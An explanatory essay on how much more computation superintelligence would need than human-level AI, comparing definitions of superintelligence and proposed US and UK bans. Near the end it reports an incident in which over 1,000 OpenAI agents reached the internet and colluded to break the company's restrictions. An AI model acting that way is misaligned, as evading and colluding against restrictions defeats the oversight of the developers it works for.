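# How much more computation superintelligence would need than human-level AI, and how to define superintelligence

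## Computation, software efficiency and human-level AI

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human-level artificial general intelligence, or human-level AGI, is AI that does nearly all of them about as well as a person. To estimate how soon superintelligence might follow human-level AGI, forecasters often ask how many times more computation it would need. That multiple is the compute gap. Researchers can estimate how fast computing power and the efficiency of AI software grow, so they can convert a thousandfold gap, for example, into a rough number of years. Both "computation" and "human level" can mean several things, which complicates these estimates.

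Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because these numbers are so large, researchers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000.

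### Training, running and experimenting

By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of a word). Running the finished model, called inference, takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it processes during inference.

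If training took 100 days, the computers must have run at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By the same arithmetic, they could afterwards run about 350,000 copies of the model, each producing ten tokens a second, though real machines would manage fewer because moving data also takes time. Before the final run, the developers presumably tested ideas on small models. A thousand trials, each a thousandth the size of the final run, would use another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training figure for the finished model does not include this experiment compute.

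The three quantities grow at different rates. If a model has ten times as many parameters and is trained on ten times as much text, training compute rises a hundredfold, but compute per token rises only tenfold. The same improvement could therefore be correctly described as using either a hundred times or ten times more compute.

Hardware changes can also make the capacity to run AI agents grow faster than raw computing capacity. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the first grew 4.6-fold worldwide while the second grew 2.6-fold. The computation needed for experiments is harder to estimate, because good ideas vary widely in how much computation they take to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and concluded that developers could have made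 half of them with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Effective compute

Better software gets more ability out of the same chips. Researchers put hardware and software gains on one scale with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency relative to a stated base year.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. (A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress, driven by AI improving its own software, on a fixed stock of chips.) A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Physical computation has tripled and software efficiency has risen by a factor of a little more than three, so effective compute, the product of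 the two, has gone up tenfold. It would also have gone up tenfold if the company had bought no more chips and made its software ten times as efficient. A forecast of a tenfold increase in effective compute may therefore involve ten times as much hardware or no additional hardware.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Data may well account for more of this progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of yearly model recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.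 That is slower than most estimates, but the experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less compute than a leading model uses in training, and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

Many software improvements give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which the transformer first appeared in 2017 gives a 91-fold advantage. The gain from software therefore depends partly on how much computation the chips provide. In Davidson's example, retraining with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP cuts the measured software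 gain from about 3.3 to 2.5. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice because companies probably re-measure every few months, but that is a guess about private data.

### How fast it grows

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the simplest estimate of the overall rate. It multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for growing spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They call this estimate conservative and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds.

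The algorithmic factor is the shakiest of the three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about six, and their method shows why nobody knows it well. They first combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single ability score for each model. Then they fitted a simple relation between ability and training compute:

C = k ln F + b

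Here C is the ability score, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

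The result depends entirely on k, which is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. Allowing for statistical error as well, k could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The same fit can convert a difference in ability into a difference in computation, as any estimate of the compute gap must. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. With unchanged software, a gain of that size would take about 28 times the training compute at the average k, about 16 times at the highest of the three k values, and more than 100 times at the lowest. An extrapolation to a system nobody has built must be less certain than this comparison between two existing models that people have tested thoroughly.

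Physical computation is easier to count. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. This figure includes the effects of both better chips and bigger budgets. DeepMind's 2.5 covers only spending, so the comparable DeepMind number is 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75.

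The total stock of chips has grown faster than recent sales. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold, the stock's growth must slow towards that rate. For now, the leading companies are growing faster than the market. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports a fourfold yearly rise for Anthropic and a threefold rise for OpenAI. Tenfold growth in effective compute therefore looks cautious for a leading company and, unless algorithms improve faster than threefold a year, somewhat generous for the world.

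These differences affect forecast dates considerably. At tenfold growth a year, an increase of three orders of magnitude takes three years. With the sixfold estimate in place of DeepMind's algorithmic factor, it takes 2.2 years. If algorithms stopped improving and only the chips and budgets grew, it would take a little over five years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶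 FLOP.

Kaplan's statement fits the sixfold estimate better than the threefold one. With factors of 3 for algorithms and 3.75 for hardware and spending, algorithms would have contributed slightly less than half of the growth, so they would not have dominated it. Ho and colleagues also needed figures for training compute, and if outsiders increasingly overestimated those figures, the method would understate progress in software.

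Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for training models. Developing a model can take a very large amount of compute for experiments even if training it takes a modest amount.

### When AI does the research

All these growth rates come from a period in which people did most of the research, and that is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their own successors. AI systems propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments, and the results make AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run a more capable system, or more copies of the old one, to do more research. Genewein and colleagues note that this loop could in principle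 keep raising the growth rate until some friction slows it. One possible friction is limited computation for experiments, since an idea is worth little until somebody tests it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes that share. Faster researchers give a company reason to buy more computation for their experiments, and once Tadepalli accounts for that purchase, AI's share falls below half. If Tadepalli is right, more capable AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would speed it up by less than METR's estimate suggests.

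### Which human?

Estimating the compute gap between human-level AI and superintelligence also requires specifying which humans define "human level". The median adult cannot write a compiler or prove a research theorem, so a system could match the median adult at those tasks with almost no ability to do them. A working professional is a more demanding standard, and the best expert in each field is more demanding still. A system that matched the best expert in every field would surpass every person alive, because nobody is the best at everything. Some people would call that system human-level and others would call it superintelligent.

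The choice of starting point can affect the estimate more than the other uncertainties do. Suppose, for illustration, that going from a typical professional's level to the best experts' level takes 100 times more effective compute, and that going from there to superintelligence takes another 1,000 times more. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would then be a factor of 100,000 if human-level means a typical professional, but 1,000 if it means the best experts.

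The uneven abilities of real systems make this problem worse. Genewein and colleagues list things that AI had done by 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but they acknowledge that a large number of cognitive tasks may still require people. AI systems also differ from one another in what they do well. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability score predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

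AI will probably not reach human level on a single day, so the size of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on how AGI is defined. If an author declares AGI only when the last important skill reaches the human standard, the system will already be far better than people at most of the others, and the remaining gap may be short. Defining AGI by average performance would place it earlier and leave a larger gap.

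Cost makes it even harder to say when AI reaches human level. A system might match an expert only by running for weeks on many chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Whether AI counts as human-level when it first matches an expert at great expense, or only once it can do so cheaply, also depends on the definition.

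An estimate of how much more computation superintelligence needs therefore has to specify the kind of computation and the human level it starts from.

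## What a definition of superintelligence must specify

The size of the compute gap depends just as much on where superintelligence begins. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an intelligence explosion.

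Good also made a very early estimate of the gap, in money rather than computation. He was answering people who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when it is easier to produce human brains by having children. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he offered no calculation. If the extra money all went on hardware, the gap would be a factor of two. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, closing it would take under four months.

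Good specified that the machine must beat the cleverest person at everything, but not by how much. He also didn't specify how long the machine may take or whether the person has a library or a computer. And because he compared the machine with one person at a time, it could satisfy his definition and still lose to a large laboratory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the other standard wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes him as defining a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Unlike Good, Bostrom allows a few exceptions by writing "virtually all". His "humans" is also vaguer than Good's "any man however clever", since it could refer to typical adults or to the best experts. Bostrom deliberately left open how the system works, so it need not be a computer.

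### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence, which he called speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to that chapter of the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Each form uses computation differently.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. It performs the same operations in less time, so each running copy needs more FLOP/s, but no more FLOP for each task. Its speed has a practical limit because a language model produces tokens in sequence, each depending on the ones before. Extra chips speed up a copy only as far as engineers can divide the work on a single token among them.

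A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, adds that their combined performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of members, plus whatever compute they use to communicate. It is much less clear how much the group's ability grows. A commenter on the reading guide reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that the easy discoveries were made first. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment was far harder than the last. If they are right, extra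 researchers may still be quite productive even though output per head falls. The fall in advances per scientist is not enough to show which side is right.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. It probably needs a better model, which would take more training compute, more experiments to find better methods, or both. It may also use more inference compute for each answer. According to the reading guide, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of thought by a particular factor, whereas "ten times faster" and "ten times as many" are clear.

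Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For instance, a large, fast team of human-level systems might design a system that thinks better than any of them. A forecaster would then have to count the computation for the team's research as well as for the system it builds.

### A checklist

A definition of superintelligence must specify at least eight things to be usable in a numerical forecast or a legal ban.

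1. The people compared against. Typical adults, the best person in each field and a large organisation are opponents of very different strength. Genewein and colleagues choose large groups of experts.

2. The margin. "Greatly exceeds" could mean winning 60 contests out of 100, or doing in a day what takes the best expert ten years. If each step up in ability multiplies the computation required, a slightly wider margin can make the gap many times larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the margin in gaps between people.

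3. The breadth of tasks. A few tasks may need far more computation than all the others, so "all", "virtually all" and "most" can give very different answers. It also matters whether physical work counts, since robots have lagged behind software.

4. One system or many copies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running instances. Under that rule a human-level system might qualify once its owner ran enough copies, with no further training. It would not qualify if each copy had to pass alone.

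5. The time allowed and the cost. As Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out, a system with unlimited time might succeed without much intelligence, simply by trying a vast number of possible solutions. A limit on time or money rules this out, and it also caps the inference compute for each task.

6. The tools and knowledge that the people have. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on levels of AGI, give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would tell a buyer little, because real drivers have them. But if people may use any tool, no AI can ever outperform them, because they could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving the people only the technology of 2010.

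7. Reliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 steps only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot correct them. Where somebody can check the answers cheaply, more attempts help: at a 10% success rate, 44 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, for 44 times the inference compute. Where nobody can check them, this does not work.

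8. The kind of compute. The gap may be in training, inference or experiment compute, physical or effective, and each gives a different number.

### One system and three requests

Suppose the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters works as well as a human professional when it produces ten tokens a second. One copy then needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In a week it produces about 6 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

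A customer who wants the same work done ten times faster needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and gets the result in about 17 hours. That is ten times the FLOP/s but the same total FLOP. In practice, the faster run would need somewhat more computing capacity, because chips that share the work of one copy lose time passing data to each other.

Another customer wants 1,000 copies at the original speed. The copies need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a week of their work takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the model. Again, the price depends only on inference compute. The benefit depends on the job. If a twentieth of a project must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies finish it a little under 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies are hardly faster.

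A third customer wants answers that no human could reach. Running the model faster or in more copies may not be enough. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of a system does not make each one more intelligent, although an organisation of them might be. Letting the model think for longer often helps, but how much it helps can only be measured by testing. To estimate the computation needed, the developer must have an empirical law that relates computation to ability and must know how much ability the answers require.

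Genewein and colleagues recommend basing such extrapolations on the relation fitted by Ho and colleagues, in which ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. At Ho and colleagues' average estimate, a gain of one point on the ability scale takes about 380 times as much training compute if the software stays the same, and a gain of two points takes nearly 150,000 times as much. Nobody knows how many points separate superintelligence from human-level AI on that scale.

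The same difficulty affects models of self-improving AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models often track efficiency and leave out intelligence. They calculate the amount of AI labour by multiplying the computation devoted to research by the efficiency of the software. As efficiency rises, the same chips do the work of more human-level researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it a lower bound on what could happen, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Leaving out intelligence avoids the problem of measuring it, but it also means these models cannot be used to predict when a quality superintelligence would arrive.

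### Ranking systems against people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is whether it does one clearly defined set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones. Above Level 1, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

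| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) |

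A general system at Level 2 is a "Competent AGI", which Morris and colleagues consider the closest match to most older ideas of AGI. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. To qualify for either level, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks is enough, but they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%.

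The levels specify which people to compare against more clearly than Good or Bostrom did. They are less useful for estimating computation, because percentiles rank people without measuring how far apart their abilities are. The best mathematician in a thousand might be slightly or enormously better than the tenth best, and the computation needed to close that gap would differ accordingly. Level 5 requires no minimum margin. Both a system slightly better than the best person at each task and one a million times more capable would be superintelligences on this scale, though the first would not meet Good's definition.

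Other researchers have found the framework too coarse or too loose. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five grades of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of AGI, praises the framework's explicit treatment of generality but finds that it needs to explain in more detail how percentiles relate to levels, and that it has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the levels, concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, nobody can reliably place a system at the 90th or 99th percentile.

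### Scoring systems without people

Legg and Hutter took a different approach and left people out of the definition. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

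E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Σ adds the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

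On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best of them scores higher, because it earns some reward in many environments.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in earlier work. At every step, AIXI considers all computable environments that fit its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

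No computer can calculate either the score or AIXI's actions. Finding K(μ) would require knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives another reason why AIXI's actions can't be calculated. If a program could calculate them, an environment could run that program to get AIXI's next prediction and do something else every time. That environment would be computable, which is a contradiction, because AIXI provably learns to predict every computable environment it interacts with.

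Hutter also designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It tries every program up to a chosen length, gives each a fixed time to propose an action, and takes the proposal it can show to be best. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* puts the computation for each step at about t × 2^l, where t is the time limit and l is the maximum length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the computation, so a thousandfold increase would allow programs only about ten bits longer. At 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there are around 10³⁰ programs to try. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. Training finds useful programs without trying them all, so real AI systems may not need computation to grow this fast.

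The measure has other weaknesses for defining superintelligence. K(μ) depends on the choice of reference computer, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a bad choice can change the ranking so much that they called the measure "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score also cannot exceed 1, because neither the weights nor the rewards can add up to more than 1. If a person scored 0.2, no system could score ten times as much, but Legg and Hutter did not know what a person would score.

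They also deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it means we could not tell from even a perfect score how much computation a superintelligence needed.

### Without a single scale

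Some critics think the search for a scale is a mistake. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts" that have confused thinking about advanced AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they prefer to discuss capability and power separately. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very capable, and directing it to become a growing share of human work. On their view, what a system has the power to do in the world matters more than how far it outscores people. *Keep the Future Human* similarly denies that there is any single human level to exceed.

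A definition can survive this objection if it lists tasks and margins without combining them into a total. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attempts such a definition. It sorts tasks into families and compares the AI with a team of experts under the same conditions, including limits on price. For each family, it divides the AI's average lead by the standard error, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance. The AI passes if the result reaches a threshold such as 2, and it must pass in every family to count as a superintelligence.

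This rule tests whether the AI's lead is real, not whether it is large. If the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, the AI needs an average lead of 4 points in a family of 25 tasks, but only 0.2 points in a family of 10,000. A longer test therefore makes superintelligence easier to reach. For "greatly exceeds" to be meaningful, the definition must also set a minimum size for the lead.

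*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to lists of any kind, arguing that the number of possible skills is unlimited, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. But a list can include speed of adaptation. Morris and colleagues, for example, want a test to which people keep adding tasks, and a definition could limit how long a system has to learn each one.

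Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which is useful for estimating computation. Power depends on money, legal permission and access to the physical world, which no amount of computation can guarantee. An estimate of how much more computation superintelligence needs than human-level AI can therefore only be about capability, and predicting that AI will take control requires further arguments. Some tasks involve both capability and power. Developing a drug, for example, takes clinical trials as well as good ideas, and the trials take time however fast the AI thinks.

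A drawback of giving up the single scale is that each task may have its own compute gap. Suppose a developer needs ten times more computation to exceed people by the required margin in nine families of tasks, and a million times more in a tenth. The gap is then one order of magnitude if superintelligence requires reaching that margin in nine of the ten families, and six orders if it requires all ten.

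## Definitions of superintelligence in proposed laws

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed definitions of superintelligence that courts would have to apply. The most prominent American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled in full on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the US, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

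### The Sanders-Casar bill

The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that meets either of two conditions. The first is that its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that it could easily be modified to reach that level. The second is that it could devise and carry out a plan to take power away from humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

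Under the performance test, human-level AGI already counts as superintelligence because it matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so getting from one to the other takes no extra computation. AI might meet this legal definition before it reached human-level AGI, since "a broad range" of tasks can be far fewer than nearly all of them. The press release that came with the summary, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, set a slightly higher threshold, at systems that "surpass human intelligence".

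The full text, now public as Senate bill S. 5493, is closer to the press release. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill drops the word "match", but this makes little difference to the computation needed, because the bill sets no minimum margin. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, a lead of a tenth of a point is less than a fifth of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At their average estimate, that lead takes about 1.8 times as much training compute, or three months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Which humans the systems are compared with could matter much more.

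The disempowerment test doesn't correspond to any particular amount of computation. Whether a system could overthrow a government depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and how good the defences are. A narrow system that could design a devastating pathogen might pass the test. A much more intelligent system that doesn't pursue weapons or politics might be hard to classify, because the test concerns what a system could do and nobody would have seen it try.

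The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems that meet neither test for superintelligence if they have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this term, which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

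Today's AI may well have some of these capabilities. Reason points out that the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A system that automates research is covered regardless of how much it speeds research up. This matters because whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration is due to AI. If the sponsors' description is right, the ban starts below human-level AGI, at a level of computation that companies have already reached.

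Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

### Two other bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It is mainly about testing advanced AI. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The autonomy condition would exclude a system that answered every question better than an expert but needed a person to direct each step. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, S. 2938 doesn't specify how far above human performance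 a system must be.

S. 2938 counts a system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, although Congress could approve a different definition. According to Kaplan, even some frontier Claude models used less computation than that, so a developer could build a leading model that the bill would not count as advanced.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures instead.

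Under ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The test doesn't compare AI with human thinking or require general intelligence, although these institutions are much stronger opponents than any single person. It might include a program that could only break into computers but exclude a system that outperformed every scientist. Better security on government networks would also make the test harder to meet without any change in the AI.

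The table compares the three bills on four items from the checklist for definitions.

| | Sanders-Casar bill | S. 2938 | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Humans, not specified further | Humans, not specified further | Armed forces, government, intelligence services, police |
| Margin | Any lead | Any lead | Enough to seriously damage national security |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | Cognitive performance, plus long autonomous operation | Whatever defeats the authorities |
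| Computation | Pause from 10²⁵ training operations | "Advanced" above 10²⁶ training operations | Ministers must monitor computing capacity |

The three definitions also omit other checklist items, including a budget, a time limit and a required success rate, which makes a prosecutor's job harder. Suppose a system beats experts only when a thousand copies work together for a month, at a cost of $10 million, and fails one time in five. A court would have to decide whether that system "exceeds" human performance.

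ControlAI's draft defines compute as the capacity of AI chips to perform operations, which is closer to FLOP/s than to the FLOP used in a training run. Designated suppliers would have to record who received this capacity, how much they received and, if the supplier knew, for what purpose. The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment, the same as for building a superintelligence. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it would therefore restrict AI before anyone had built a superintelligence.

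### Whether the bar should be low

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and might accept a temporary pause. But he considers a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and thinks a ban in the US alone would leave the country behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard benchmarking is.

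The benchmarking objection is strong because whether AI beats people in "most" domains depends on how someone divides up cognitive work. A regulator who counted ten branches of mathematics separately and all office work as one domain could reach the opposite conclusion from one who did the reverse. This vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a forecast. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so developers could not rely on the defense that they didn't intend to violate it.

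A low threshold would also ban useful systems. Casar hopes AI will produce medical breakthroughs, but his bill would ban a general system that was somewhat better than people at most kinds of research, even if it were easy to control. A specialised medical system could remain legal if it had none of the precursor traits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

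The main argument for a low bar is that a ban must take effect before the dangerous system exists. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But a system that passed the disempowerment test could, by definition, defeat the government the department belonged to, so a law that prohibited only such systems would apply only once nobody could enforce it. Including precursor traits in the definition lets regulators act earlier. ControlAI's draft goes further by presuming a substantial risk whenever a developer's work materially improves a listed skill, such as hacking or manipulating people.

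The sponsors also doubt that companies would notice the danger in time. Sanders's office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The incident weakens the case for a law that relies on developers to recognise when to stop, though it doesn't show that those agents were close to superintelligence.

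The benefit of a low legal bar for superintelligence depends on how much more computation than human-level AI a system would need before it could escape control, rather than before it met the legal definition.

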